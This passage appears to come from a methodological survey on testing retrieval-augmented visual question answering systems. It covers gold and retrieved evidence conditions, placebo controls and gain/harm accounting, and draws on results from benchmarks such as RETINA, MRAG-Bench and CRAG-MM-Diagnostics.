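The first bracket measures the effect of the layout, and the second measures the effect of the added object. With a second object of the same category, InfoSeek retrieval fell by 28.4 points. If the blank panel is the control, the layout accounts for 16.9 of those points and the object for 11.5. If the duplicated photograph is the control, the split is 6.2 and 22.2.

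Across both benchmarks and both kinds of object, the layout explains 60% to 74% of the drop when measured with the blank panel, and 22% to 31% when measured with the duplicate. The blank panel keeps the subject's share of the picture the same as in the two-object version, but adds a large empty area that the search may handle badly. The duplicate avoids the empty area but fills the whole picture with the right subject, which probably makes the search too easy. The true share probably lies between the two estimates, so the second object matters, but the raw drop overstates its effect.

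The evidence is stronger later in the process, where the auditors measured how often Wiki-PRF's final evidence included the right article. On InfoSeek, this fell from 48.3% with the original photograph to 37.0% with the blank panel and about 18% with either kind of second object. Even with the blank panel as the control, the second object accounts for about 63% of the drop from 48.3% to 18%. Wiki-PRF did slightly better with the duplicated photograph than with the original.

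A search that cannot process the phrase "on the right" will inevitably lose some accuracy. If it picked one of the two objects at random, it would rank the correct article first about half as often as before, but it should still place both articles near the top. Often it didn't. On InfoSeek, the share of questions with the correct article in the top 20 fell from 76.4% to 41.3% when the second object was from the same category, and to 34.4% when it was from a different one. The search seems to have trouble with mixed pictures in addition to being unable to identify which object the question means.

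In the same test, Wiki-PRF also answered some questions correctly without the right article in its evidence. On E-VQA with a second object of the same category, its evidence included that article for 4.9% of questions, but it answered 23.1% correctly. It therefore answered at least 18% of all questions correctly without the article. Another article may occasionally have contained the same answer, but most of these answers probably came from recall or guessing, since Qwen2.5-VL scored 21.9% on the repaired benchmark without retrieving anything.

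Some of the two-object questions are ambiguous. In a picture that includes the London skyscraper 30 St Mary Axe, "the building on the right" could mean several buildings. Annotators who had the correct evidence answered 86.0% to 96.0% of a sample correctly, depending on the benchmark and the kind of object. The evidence probably helped them work out which object the question meant, so the task is likely harder for a retriever, which starts without that evidence.

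### RETINA and the image-only retriever

Removing the question's text from the search query tests more directly whether a retriever needs the question. Lee and colleagues did this with MuKA, a retriever that stores each article's text with one image of its main subject, and kept the other settings the same. On E-VQA, the image-only version retained nearly 90% of the full version's recall (the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right article). MuKA's high score on E-VQA is therefore weak evidence that it combines the image with the question.

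To block this shortcut, Lee and colleagues built RETINA, a benchmark in which the photograph shows something mentioned in the article containing the evidence, rather than the article's subject. In one example, the photograph shows Llyn Trawsfynydd, a lake in Wales, and the question is which Roman fort stands on a spur near "this lake". The answer is Tomen y Mur, and the evidence is in the article on the fort. A retriever that uses only the photograph would look for the article on the lake.

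They generated the questions with a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, as follows:

1. The model extracted the people, places and things that an article mentions, with a sentence on how each relates to the article's subject.
2. For each question, the article's subject became the answer and one related thing became the content of the photograph. Another related thing supplied an extra detail to narrow down the answer.
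3. The model wrote a question that referred to the photographed thing only by a phrase such as "this lake".
4. The model reworded the question to make it harder to find the article by matching words. The researchers then removed any question for which a keyword search still found the article in its top five results.

The rewording reduced the share of questions that the keyword search could solve from about 37% to 25%, so removing the rest was necessary.

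Three people then reviewed 6,800 automatically generated questions. They found factual errors in 1.6%, but accepted only 29.16% for the test set. About three quarters of the rejected questions had more than one correct answer, and another 21% could be answered without the image. The final test set has 2,000 questions. The training set has 120,000 and did not go through this selection.

On RETINA, storing an image of each article's subject became a disadvantage. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right article was in the top five. The "unseen" questions rely on articles that were not in E-VQA's training data.

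| Retriever | Images stored with each article | InfoSeek | E-VQA | RETINA, seen | RETINA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreFLMR | None | 40.7 | 63.9 | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| MuKA | The main subject | 51.7 | 64.9 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| MIMIR | The main subject and related things | 53.3 | 65.8 | 43.2 | 36.9 |

MuKA scored 11 points higher than the text-only PreFLMR on InfoSeek but lower on RETINA, although both had trained on RETINA questions. On the unseen questions, MuKA retrieved the article about the subject of the photo more often than the article with the answer.

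MIMIR is Lee and colleagues' own retriever, and controls with the same number of images suggest that its advantage doesn't come merely from storing more of them. When Lee and colleagues removed the question's text on RETINA, MIMIR's recall fell by nearly half. The E-VQA figure is for a different retriever, MuKA, so the contrast between the two results reflects a change of retriever as well as a change of benchmark.

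MIMIR also kept more than half of its recall on RETINA when the question was removed. MIMIR stores pictures of the things an article mentions, so a photograph of the lake can again match an image attached to the article on the fort. RETINA blocks the shortcut for retrievers that store only images of the main subject, but a retriever with a wider set of images can still partly use it. The image-only run is therefore worth repeating for each new retriever, even on a benchmark designed to prevent the shortcut.

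RETINA doesn't rule out parametric recall either. Without retrieval, GPT-4o scored 35.6% on the seen questions and 37.5% on the unseen ones. With MIMIR, it scored 55.8% and 57.2%, respectively.

Lee and colleagues present RETINA as a complement to the older benchmarks, which remain in regular use. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026), published a month after the audit, reports record accuracies of 54.7% on E-VQA and 50.8% on InfoSeek. A benchmark can also leave the photograph out of the question. The questions in *CrossModalQA* (2026) describe an object's appearance in words, and the system has to find the matching visual evidence. With no photograph in the question, a search can't start from one, but the system also doesn't have to recognise anything in one, so this design can't replace a test of questions about images.

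## Removing the source and supplying the correct one

With a sound set of questions, the tester can run the basic comparison of the off, retrieved and gold conditions. In the retrieved condition, the model is given whatever the system itself finds, such as the article its retriever chose for the church.

The comparison is reliable only if the runs are otherwise matched. *Ground Then Rank* gave two off-the-shelf models the text of the top five retrieved articles. LLaVA's accuracy on E-VQA rose from 13.3% to 23.0%, and Qwen's from 21.2% to 35.6%. When the prompt also included the pictures attached to the retrieved entries and an instruction to use the most relevant one, LLaVA scored 4.0%, which is 9.3 points below its score with no source. Depending on the prompt, retrieval seems to raise or lower LLaVA's accuracy by about 10 points. Because the last run added both the pictures and the instruction,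 it doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

### Prompt and decoding

Removing the article leaves a gap in the prompt. The tester can keep the heading "Context" with nothing under it, or delete the heading and any instruction that refers to it. Either choice can affect the answers.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a text-only study, shows how much an instruction can affect a model's answers. The model scored 83.7% with no context and about six points less with clean retrieved passages. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without context and "Not enough information" with it. The prompt said to answer only from the context, and the model followed that instruction even when retrieval had missed the relevant passage. The no-context run needed a different instruction, and the paper acknowledges that 83.7% is "not a strictly matched condition".

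A safer instruction fits every run, for example "use the context if it helps, and otherwise answer from what you know". Running the off condition both with an empty slot and with the slot deleted also helps. If those two scores differ by several points, a source effect of similar size is weak evidence that the model uses the source. A product that tells its model to answer only from the context needs a separate test under that instruction.

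The runs should also share the same temperature, limit on answer length, scoring method and number of attempts. The last of these is easy to overlook. Lin and Byrne (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge*, introduced RA-VQA, a system that trains its retriever and answer generator together. It writes one answer for each of five retrieved documents and keeps the answer with the highest value of

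p(document | question) · p(answer | question, document)

where "question" includes a text description of the image. The version without retrieval writes a single answer. The full system therefore has up to five candidates to choose from, and some of its advantage could come from having that choice. Five irrelevant documents would preserve the choice while removing the useful facts.

### Removing the source at test time or retraining without it

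If a system was trained with a source, the tester can switch the source off at test time or train a second model without it. Switching it off takes less compute, but it gives the system unfamiliar input, which can make the source seem more valuable than it is. For example, a generator that always had five documents during training may have learned to search them for a suitable phrase, and may never have had to answer from the question alone.

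Setting an added module's output to zero can make the module look indispensable even when it carries no information about the question. Suppose the module outputs the same numbers for every question. The rest of the network has still adjusted to receiving those numbers, so setting them to zero may ruin the answers. Replacing the output with its average over many questions also removes the information but disrupts the network less, and in this case it would change nothing.

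Write A(T, on) and A(T, off) for the accuracy of the model trained with the source, and A(N, off) for the model trained without it. Then

A(T, on) − A(T, off) = [A(T, on) − A(N, off)] + [A(N, off) − A(T, off)]

The left side is the drop from switching the source off. The first bracket is the advantage over a model that never had the source, and the second is the penalty for removing it from a model that was trained with it. With invented scores of 54%, 38% and 46%, in the order of the definitions, the drop is 16 points but the advantage is only 8. An operator who wants to know what happens if the search service fails needs the drop, while a developer deciding whether to build the retriever needs the advantage.

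Lin and Byrne removed the source by retraining the generator without documents. On OK-VQA, this generator had a VQA Score of 46.16, while the full system with five documents had 53.81. VQA Scores give partial credit for answers that only one or two annotators gave. Adding a retriever that stayed fixed while the generator trained gave 51.22, so training the retriever and generator jointly accounts for 2.59 of the 7.65-point difference.

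Even in this comparison, the two models had different training targets. The generator with documents learned to produce whichever accepted answer appeared in the document it was reading, while the generator without documents learned to produce only the most popular answer. When Lin and Byrne trained the full system to produce the most popular answer for every document, it scored 52.67, so about 1.1 points of its advantage depend on the training targets.

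Retraining also lets the model without the source learn to guess common answers from the benchmark. Lin and Byrne's generator still scored 28.05 when given the question without a description of the image. About three quarters of the training answers also appear among the test answers, and the model had learned a stock answer for each question, such as "hawk" for "What type of bird is this?" When both models have trained on the benchmark, these guesses largely cancel out in the difference between their scores.

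Lin and Byrne averaged three training runs for each system to even out chance differences. Instead of training two models, a tester can train one and leave the source out of a random share of its training examples, but this also changes the system being tested. Testers can't usually retrain commercial models, but these were presumably trained on many prompts both with and without documents, so removing the source at test time is less of a departure from their training.

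### Gains and harms

A difference between two accuracies does not show how many answers changed. For that, the tester has to compare the two runs question by question. In this invented example with 100 questions, accuracy rises by 3 points:

| | Right with the source | Wrong with the source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the source | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| Wrong without the source | 10 | 40 | 50 |
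| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The source corrected 10 answers and spoiled 7. If b is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in both runs, accuracy is b + gain with the source and b + harm without it. Subtracting gives

net change = (b + gain) − (b + harm) = gain − harm

The two accuracies determine the difference between the gain and the harm but barely constrain the size of either. With accuracies of 50% and 53%, the harm could be anything from 0 to 47 points, and the gain would be 3 points larger.

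A system with 3 gains and no harms rarely finds anything useful, so it needs a better source or retriever. The system in the table often finds useful information but also misleads the model on 14% of the questions it could already answer, so it would benefit from knowing when to ignore the source. If it always knew this in advance, it would score 60%. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) trains a classifier on the model's internal states to decide whether to use the results of a Google search for similar images. The paper calls questions that the model gets wrong only because of the retrieved images "harmful samples". Using the classifier worked better than always using the images on InfoSeek, OK-VQA and E-VQA, though the size of the improvement varied.

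Some changed answers have nothing to do with the source. If a model samples its answers, some will differ between two identical off runs, which adds to both the gains and the harms. The tester can estimate this effect by running the off condition twice and making the same table to compare the two runs. Studies of visual tools also split the gains and harms into four parts, because merely offering a model a tool can change its answer.

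### Hit Success Ratio and Free Success Rate

Lin and Byrne proposed two measures based on the same comparison. Let S be the set of answers that the annotators gave, ŷ the answer of the system with documents, and ŷ_NoDPR the answer of the version trained without them. (DPR, or dense passage retrieval, is the type of retriever they used.) For each question,

Hit Success Ratio (HSR) = 1{ŷ ∈ S and ŷ_NoDPR ∉ S}

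Free Success Rate (FSR) = 1{ŷ ∈ S and ŷ_NoDPR ∈ S}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reported figures are averages over the test set. Lin and Byrne describe HSR as counting questions that need external knowledge and FSR as counting those that don't. The table gives their results on OK-VQA, in percent. Exact match is the share of questions for which the system gave any of the annotators' answers.

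| System | HSR | FSR | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier joint training method | 12.28 | 40.24 | 52.52 |
| RA-VQA with a fixed retriever | 15.01 | 40.76 | 55.77 |
| RA-VQA, 5 documents | 16.75 | 41.97 | 58.72 |
| RA-VQA, 50 documents | 17.32 | 42.09 | 59.41 |

In every row, HSR and FSR add up to exact match, because together they cover all the questions that the system answers correctly with documents. Neither counts the questions it gets wrong with documents, including those it would have answered correctly without them. In the invented example, HSR would be 10% and FSR 43%, and neither would count the 7 spoiled answers. HSR is therefore the gain from documents before subtracting the answers they spoil.

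The harm can be recovered from the accuracy of the off model, since

harm = exact match without documents − FSR

*Fine-grained Late-interaction Multi-modal Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up paper, gives the figures needed to calculate the harm for a version with a better retriever. Exact match was 51.38% without documents and 58.85% with them, a net gain of about 7.5 points. HSR, the share of all answers that the system corrected, was 17.62%, so FSR must have been 41.23%. The system therefore spoiled about 10.2% of all answers, or about a fifth of those that the model without documents had got right. Lin, Chen and colleagues say that HSR reflects the "net value" of the documents, but the net gain was less than half of HSR.

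Some of those 10 points probably come from training the two models separately, since they would have disagreed on some questions even if neither had any documents. The same applies to HSR. Training the off model twice and counting the disagreements between the two runs would show how much of each figure to discount.

HSR can also make a source look less useful than it is. When Lin and colleagues replaced the generator with BLIP 2, a stronger vision-language model, HSR fell from 17.62% to 9.38%. Yet retrieval improved the VQA Score by nearly as much as before, 6.6 points compared with 7.3. The most likely explanation is that retrieval turned far fewer of BLIP 2's correct answers into wrong ones, which HSR doesn't measure.

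HSR is still useful for diagnosing why a system falls short. The RAG system in the table retrieved a document containing an accepted answer slightly more often than RA-VQA with a fixed retriever (82.34% of questions compared with 81.25%), but its HSR was 2.7 points lower. Lin and Byrne attribute this to RAG's training, which rewards the retriever for a document whenever the generator answers correctly, even if the generator could have done so without it. On a dataset with many such questions, the retriever learns to favour documents that did not contribute to the answer.

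### What the gold condition adds

Adding the gold condition to the other two splits the errors that the model makes without a source into three parts:

100 − off = (retrieved − off) + (gold − retrieved) + (100 − gold)

The gain in accuracy from having no source to having the retrieved source shows what the source already contributes. The further gain from supplying the correct source shows how much accuracy is lost in retrieval. The remaining gap to a perfect score comes from errors in reading or reasoning, or from faulty labels such as InfoSeek's unsupported answers.

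*Find The Gap* (Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) makes this comparison on KRVQA, a dataset whose questions combine facts from a knowledge base with facts about the image. A network trained for the task scored 15.4% with neither set of facts, 44.4% with retrieved facts and 89.5% with gold facts. Retrieval therefore added 29.0 points, and replacing the retrieved facts with gold ones added another 45.1. The remaining 10.5 points were lost to errors in reading the facts or in the labels. A prompted language model showed a similar pattern, scoring 19.8%, 40.5% and 87.9%.

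The retrieved condition made the task easier because the facts about the image came from descriptions that people had written. With automatically generated descriptions, retrieval accuracy fell from 60% to around 19%. The gold condition also made the task easier. The simplest KRVQA questions rest on one fact with three elements, such as "people – try to catch – frisbee". Two of the elements appear in the question and the third is the answer, so a model given only that fact can pick the element missing from the question. The language model scored 98.1% on these questions and 80.7% on those that needed two facts.

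Experimenters must also choose how much evidence to supply. *M³-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that involve several subjects and several steps, reports average accuracy of 49.9% with the exact supporting sentence, about 45% with the whole section and about 35% with only the names of the subjects. If a system retrieves sections, supplying the correct section is the fairer comparison, because supplying the sentence would count as retrieval errors nearly 5 points that the model loses in finding the right sentence within the section. Even with the exact sentence, the best model reached only 58.7%, so a perfect retriever would still leave many errors on these questions.

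Unlike gold evidence, retrieved evidence may lack the right document and usually contains wrong ones. *MRAG-Suite* (2025) separates these two problems by also testing a mixture of gold documents and distractors. On questions about scientific papers, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a recall score of 21.8% with distractors alone, 29.6% with the mixture and 33.4% with gold documents alone. Adding the gold documents raised recall by 7.8 points, and removing the distractors raised it by another 3.8. A developer could reduce the number of distractors by passing fewer documents to the model, without improving the search.

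Gold evidence can also reveal the answer to a step that the model should work out. In *CrossModalQA*, some questions require the system to identify something from text before it can find the right image. GPT-4o sometimes did better with the gold images alone than with both the gold images and text. *CrossModalQA* attributes this to the image revealing what the model was supposed to identify. A high gold score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that the model can follow the full chain.

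### MRAG-Bench

*MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study to use all three conditions with images as the source. It has 1,353 multiple-choice questions for which another picture should help more than text. For example, a car photographed from above may be hard to recognise, but a picture of its front makes it easy. People and 14 models answered the questions with no added images, with five images found by a standard image retriever, and with five selected by hand as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and six of the models. Random guessing would score about 25%.

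| | No added images | Retrieved images | Gold images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.5 | 61.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 69.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 61.7 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.9 | 63.6 | 71.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.3 | 50.1 | 59.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.0 | 46.0 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 43.4 | 34.7 | 50.3 |

Gold images raised people's accuracy by 33.2 points and GPT-4o's by 5.8, which Hu and colleagues present as evidence that models make poor use of visual knowledge. But GPT-4o started with fewer errors to correct, so it is fairer to compare the share of initial errors that the images removed. That share was 54% for people, 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-4o. By this measure, people benefited nearly three times as much as GPT-4o, rather than nearly six times as much.

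Nine of the ten open models did worse with retrieved images than with none, while all ten improved with gold images. The nine could evidently benefit from good images, but the bad ones among those retrieved hurt them more than the good ones helped. Without the gold condition, a tester might have concluded that these models couldn't use images at all. The four proprietary models all improved with retrieved images, though GPT-4o improved by only 0.3 points.

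Gold images did not help everywhere, so accuracy with gold evidence is not a strict upper limit on what a model can do. On questions that ask what is missing from an incomplete object, a single picture of the complete object raised human accuracy from 58.8% to 83.3% but lowered the accuracy of 11 of the 14 models. GPT-4o fell from 47.6% to 31.0% on these questions, even though its overall accuracy rose by 5.8 points. The form of the evidence also mattered. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, gold images raised accuracy from 43.5% to 53.0%, but adding correct text to them lowered it to 47.8%.

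These models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) ran all three conditions on five families of open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. *SieveVL* (2026) tested ways of reordering retrieved images before a 27-billion-parameter model answers. On questions about objects seen from an unusual angle or partly hidden, its method scored 62.3%, compared with 60.2% for the standard retriever's order. Both conditions used retrieved images, so the comparison measures the value of better ordering, not what the images add to the model's own knowledge.

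### Supplying correct information one stage at a time

The gold condition treats everything before the final answer as one step. Testers can separate the stages within that step by correcting them one at a time. *DocScope* (2026) did this for questions about long documents. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models the correct pages, then also the location of the relevant regions on those pages, and finally the facts in those regions. Extracting the facts was the main difficulty.

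*CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (Oh, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind for knowledge-based VQA. It uses 1,149 questions from CRAG-MM, a benchmark of photographs like those smart glasses would take, with an average of 12.5 objects in each. For each question, it adds the region containing the relevant object, the object's name and a version of the question that includes that name. For example, "Is this car sold in South America?" became "Is the Lexus GX 470 sold in South America?"

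Llama-3.2-11B, several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were tested on three stages: locating the object, naming it and answering the question. The Qwen models were good at drawing a box around the object, with up to 67.8% correct, and GPT-5 was much worse. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the best at naming the object, though GPT-5 still failed on about 40% of questions. A model has to pick out an object in some way before it can name it, so the box test probably measured GPT-5's ability to write coordinates more than its ability to find objects.

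The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models answered correctly with different kinds of help. Questions that name the object come without the photograph.

| What the model receives | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 26.2 | 48.9 |
| Photograph and image search results | 27.2 | 61.5 |
| Photograph and retrieved text | 31.0 | 56.7 |
| Photograph and both | 34.4 | 61.5 |
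| Both, with the image search limited to an automatic crop of the object | 34.7 | 62.2 |
| Both, with the search limited to the correct region | 36.1 | 62.2 |
| Object's name in the question, no retrieval | 34.7 | 59.6 |
| Object's name in the question, retrieved text | 57.2 | 73.3 |

Errors in locating the object account for little of the loss. The full system with automatic cropping improved on the photograph alone by 13.3 points for GPT-5 and 8.5 for Qwen, but cropping contributed only 0.7 of those points for GPT-5 and 0.3 for Qwen. Supplying the correct region added another 1.4 points for Qwen and nothing for GPT-5.

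Oh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is retrieving knowledge and reasoning about it, because supplying the object's name removed only 20.9% of GPT-5's errors in runs without retrieval. But when the models also had retrieved text, the name removed 38% of errors for both GPT-5 and Qwen. A search for "Is this car sold in South America?" doesn't identify the car, while a search that includes "Lexus GX 470" can find the right page. For Qwen, the name alone added 8.5 points, retrieved text alone added 4.8, and the two together added 31.0.

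The value of correcting one stage therefore depends on what the other stages are doing, and the value of adding a source depends on which sources the model already has. Retrieved text raised GPT-5's score by 7.8 points when the model had only the photograph, but did not raise it when the model already had the image search results. An ablation that adds components in a single order will attribute most of the gain to whichever comes first, so testers should try more than one order. Oh and colleagues do recognise the link between naming and retrieval when they advise developers to identify the object first and then search for text about it.

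Even with the object's name and retrieved text, GPT-5 got 26.7% of the questions wrong and Qwen 42.8%. The study has no run with a gold passage, so it can't show how many of these errors came from search and how many from reading. It does include a manual review of 200 failures, sampled from runs in which the image search used the correct region. The review attributed 55% of Qwen's failures to misidentifying the object and 23% to missing knowledge. For GPT-5, the figures were 25% and 21%, and in another 41% of cases it was unclear which stage had failed. When GPT-5 gave the wrong number of generations for the Nissan Armada, for instance, it might have mistaken the car for another model or recognised it and had the wrong fact.

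## Replacing the source with random or irrelevant content

Adding a source can also lengthen the input, change the prompt, add weights or alter training, so comparing a model with and without its source measures these side effects together with the effect of the content. A placebo, such as random or irrelevant text, keeps the side effects but removes the useful content. The content effect is accuracy with the real source minus accuracy with the placebo, and the placebo effect is accuracy with the placebo minus accuracy with no source. Together they equal the total gain from the source. Both depend on the choice of placebo. If a model scores 3 points lower with one placebo than with another, the content effect of the same source is 3 points larger when measured against the first.

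### Choosing a placebo

| Placebo | In the church example | What it keeps the same | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Random words or characters, as long as the article | Length | It doesn't read like an article, so the model may treat it differently |
| Off-topic document | An article about a river | Length, layout, ordinary language | It may contain dates that the model copies |
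| Shuffled source | The article that belongs to another question in the test | All of the above, and the overall mix of articles | It may give a false date, or the right one if two questions share a subject |
| Scrambled source | The right article with its words in random order | Length and vocabulary | It still contains "1955" and the church's name |
| More of the same | Extra crops of a picture the system already has | The number of images or tokens | The extra crops may be useful in themselves |

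The content effect looks too small if the placebo leaks useful content and too large if the placebo misleads the model. Testers can catch obvious leaks by searching the placebo for the accepted answer and the subject's name. Misleading content is harder to avoid, since almost any realistic article contains statements that are false of the church. Testers can therefore run two placebos with different weaknesses, such as random text and a shuffled source. If both give similar content effects, the choice between them hardly matters. Random placebos also need several draws, because a single draw may be unusually helpful or harmful.

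A placebo used only at test time can't detect what the source did during training, so the tester has to train a model with the placebo to measure that. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, give an example from outside vision-language research. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" often can't answer "Who taught Aristotle?" unless the original sentence is in its input. They trained models that always received the relevant earlier example, along with some irrelevant ones, and these did much better on reversed questions. Because retrieval also puts more text into each training batch and makes the inputs more varied, they trained two controls, one with larger batches and one that retrieved only irrelevant examples. Neither improved much on the reversed questions, so the benefit depended on retrieving the relevant example.

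### Pointing a model at random parts of the image

The best-known placebo test in visual question answering is by Shrestha and colleagues. They examined two training methods, HINT and SCR, which use human judgements about which parts of an image matter to a question. The model receives these judgements only during training rather than retrieving them, but the logic of the test is the same.

Both methods start from UpDn, a model that divides the image into regions and describes each with a list of numbers. They measure how strongly an answer a depends on a region v by its sensitivity:

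S(a, v) = Σⱼ ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂vⱼ

where vⱼ is the j-th number describing the region. HINT penalises the model when ranking the regions by their sensitivity for the correct answer gives a different order from the human ranking. SCR only divides the regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the model if a non-influential region matters more to the correct answer than an influential one, or if the region that matters most to the correct answer matters even more to a wrong one.

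The test was VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that has learned to guess from a question's wording will do badly on the test set. HINT and SCR raised UpDn's accuracy by 8 to 9 points, and their developers took this as a sign that the models had learned to look at the right regions.

Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the human cues with irrelevant or random ones. For the irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the regions people had ignored got the highest scores. For the random cues, they drew each score from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In one version they kept these scores fixed throughout training, and in another they drew new ones for every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

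| Cues used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training set | SCR, training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

HINT's total gain of 8.1 points consists of a placebo effect of 8.0 and a content effect of 0.1. SCR's content effect is zero when the fixed random cues are used as the placebo. Significance tests found no statistically significant difference between the versions. The result for the irrelevant cues is perhaps the most striking, because the model did just as well when the cues pointed it away from the evidence.

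The last two columns suggest where the gain came from. Every version lost between 8 and 14 points on the training set. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra penalty keeps the model from fitting the training answers too closely, which helps on VQA-CPv2 because the answer patterns learned in training are wrong on its test set. The same training should lower accuracy on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same. With human cues, both methods lowered UpDn's validation accuracy there from 64.4% to 61.3%.

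To check the explanation, they built a regulariser that uses no cues at all. Its loss is

L = BCE(P, correct answer) + BCE(P, 0)

where P is the model's list of scores for all possible answers and BCE, binary cross-entropy, measures how far those scores are from a target. The first term rewards the correct answer. The second pushes every score towards zero, whether or not the answer is right. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, this reached 48.9% on the test, and applied to all of it, 48.2%. A penalty with no information about the images was therefore enough to match HINT.

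The human cues still had some effect on the models. Those trained on human cues relied on the relevant regions more often than those trained on the placebos, though even with HINT the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 29.8% of correct answers. HINT with human cues and HINT with fixed random cues were both right or both wrong on 90.9% of test questions, compared with 96.9% for the two random versions. The human cues probably changed some answers for the better and about as many for the worse. On VQAv2, HINT also did 1.8 points better with human cues than with fixed random ones, although both did worse than using no cues.

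Accuracy on VQA-CPv2 is poor evidence of which image regions a model relies on. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that UpDn answered 36.2% of the test's questions correctly without properly relying on the relevant regions, and only 14.2% correctly while doing so. A method could therefore raise accuracy substantially without making the model rely on any new regions.

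### When the random cues do worse

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) applied the same control to a new method and got a different result. VisFIS trains the model to answer correctly when it sees only the important regions, to be unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones, and to give little weight to unimportant regions in general. Like HINT, it also compares the model's sensitivities with the human cues.

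The clearest results come from CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. On a test set with shifted answers, UpDn scored 36.8% without cues, 43.8% with correct cues and 33.3% with random cues. The 7.0-point gain from correct cues therefore combines a content effect of 10.5 points (correct versus random cues) and a placebo effect of −3.5 points (random versus no cues). Correct cues also gave the highest scores and random cues the lowest on two datasets of real photographs.

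The 10.5 points probably overstate the benefit of the correct cues, because random cues harm training in this method. If they mark the relevant object as unimportant, VisFIS teaches the model to be unsure when it sees that object. Ying and colleagues also ran a milder control that hid random regions during training but still trained the model to give the correct answer. This control scored 39.1%, which reduces the advantage of the correct cues to 4.7 points. Both controls support the claim that VisFIS learns from the cues.

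Their reruns of HINT and SCR support the earlier finding. On each of the three datasets, neither method was significantly better than the best model trained without cues.

### Random words in place of descriptions

CLIP is a vision-language model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with a text such as "A photo of a waffle" for every possible class and picks the closest. Menon and Vondrick extended this by asking GPT-3 to describe each class, for example as something "which has a round shape". Their method, DCLIP, scores each class by its average similarity to the image over all its descriptions:

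score(c, x) = (1 / |D|) · Σ sim(x, d)

where x is the image, D is the set of descriptions of class c, and the sum runs over each description d in D. DCLIP is more accurate than CLIP, which seems to show that facts from a language model help CLIP to recognise things.

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the GPT-3 descriptions used in DCLIP with random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m", and called the result WaffleCLIP. Averaged over eight datasets, CLIP scored 57.34%, DCLIP 58.56% and WaffleCLIP 58.57%. The total gain from GPT-3's descriptions was 1.22 points, and the content effect (DCLIP minus WaffleCLIP) was −0.01 points.

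Random descriptions probably help because each one still contains the class name. The added text shifts CLIP's embedding of "waffle" slightly, and averaging over many versions evens out the effects of any one wording. Adding noise directly to the embeddings didn't help, so the variation apparently has to come from the text itself.

Roth and colleagues also tried several placebos made from GPT-3's own descriptions. The results show how much the content effect depends on which placebo is used. Accuracy is again averaged over eight datasets.

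| Text added to each class name | Accuracy | Content effect against this placebo |
|---|---|---|
| The descriptions of another class | 55.03 | 3.53 |
| Descriptions drawn at random from all classes | 56.82 | 1.74 |
| Its own descriptions with the words shuffled | 57.55 | 1.01 |
| Randomly drawn descriptions, five times as many | 58.02 | 0.54 |
| One random set of descriptions shared by all classes | 58.16 | 0.40 |
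| Random words and characters | 58.57 | −0.01 |

Swapping descriptions between classes lowered accuracy below that of CLIP alone. If the waffle and soup classes trade descriptions, the added text pulls each class towards the other's images. A shared set shifts every class in a similar way, so it lowers accuracy less. The shared set is probably the best placebo in the table, since it matches DCLIP in both style and average number of descriptions. WaffleCLIP used 30 random texts per class, more than DCLIP usually has, although halving or doubling that number made little difference. Most of the placebo scores varied by 0.5 to 1.5 points across random draws, so the smaller content effects are hard to tell from zero.

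The averages also hide differences between datasets. The real descriptions scored 1.3 points higher than random text on types of aircraft, but 2.3 points lower on flowers and 1.8 lower on cars. On cars they also scored lower than no descriptions, perhaps because GPT-3 wrote similar generic descriptions for different car models from the same maker.

Meaningful text helped more when it was broad. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 what all the classes in a dataset have in common and added its answer to the prompt, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle". This context can clarify ambiguous class names, such as "boxer" in a dataset of pets. CLIP's average accuracy rose from 57.34% to 58.96%, although the method found a usable concept for only five of the eight datasets. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with vague labels such as "Industrial", adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%.

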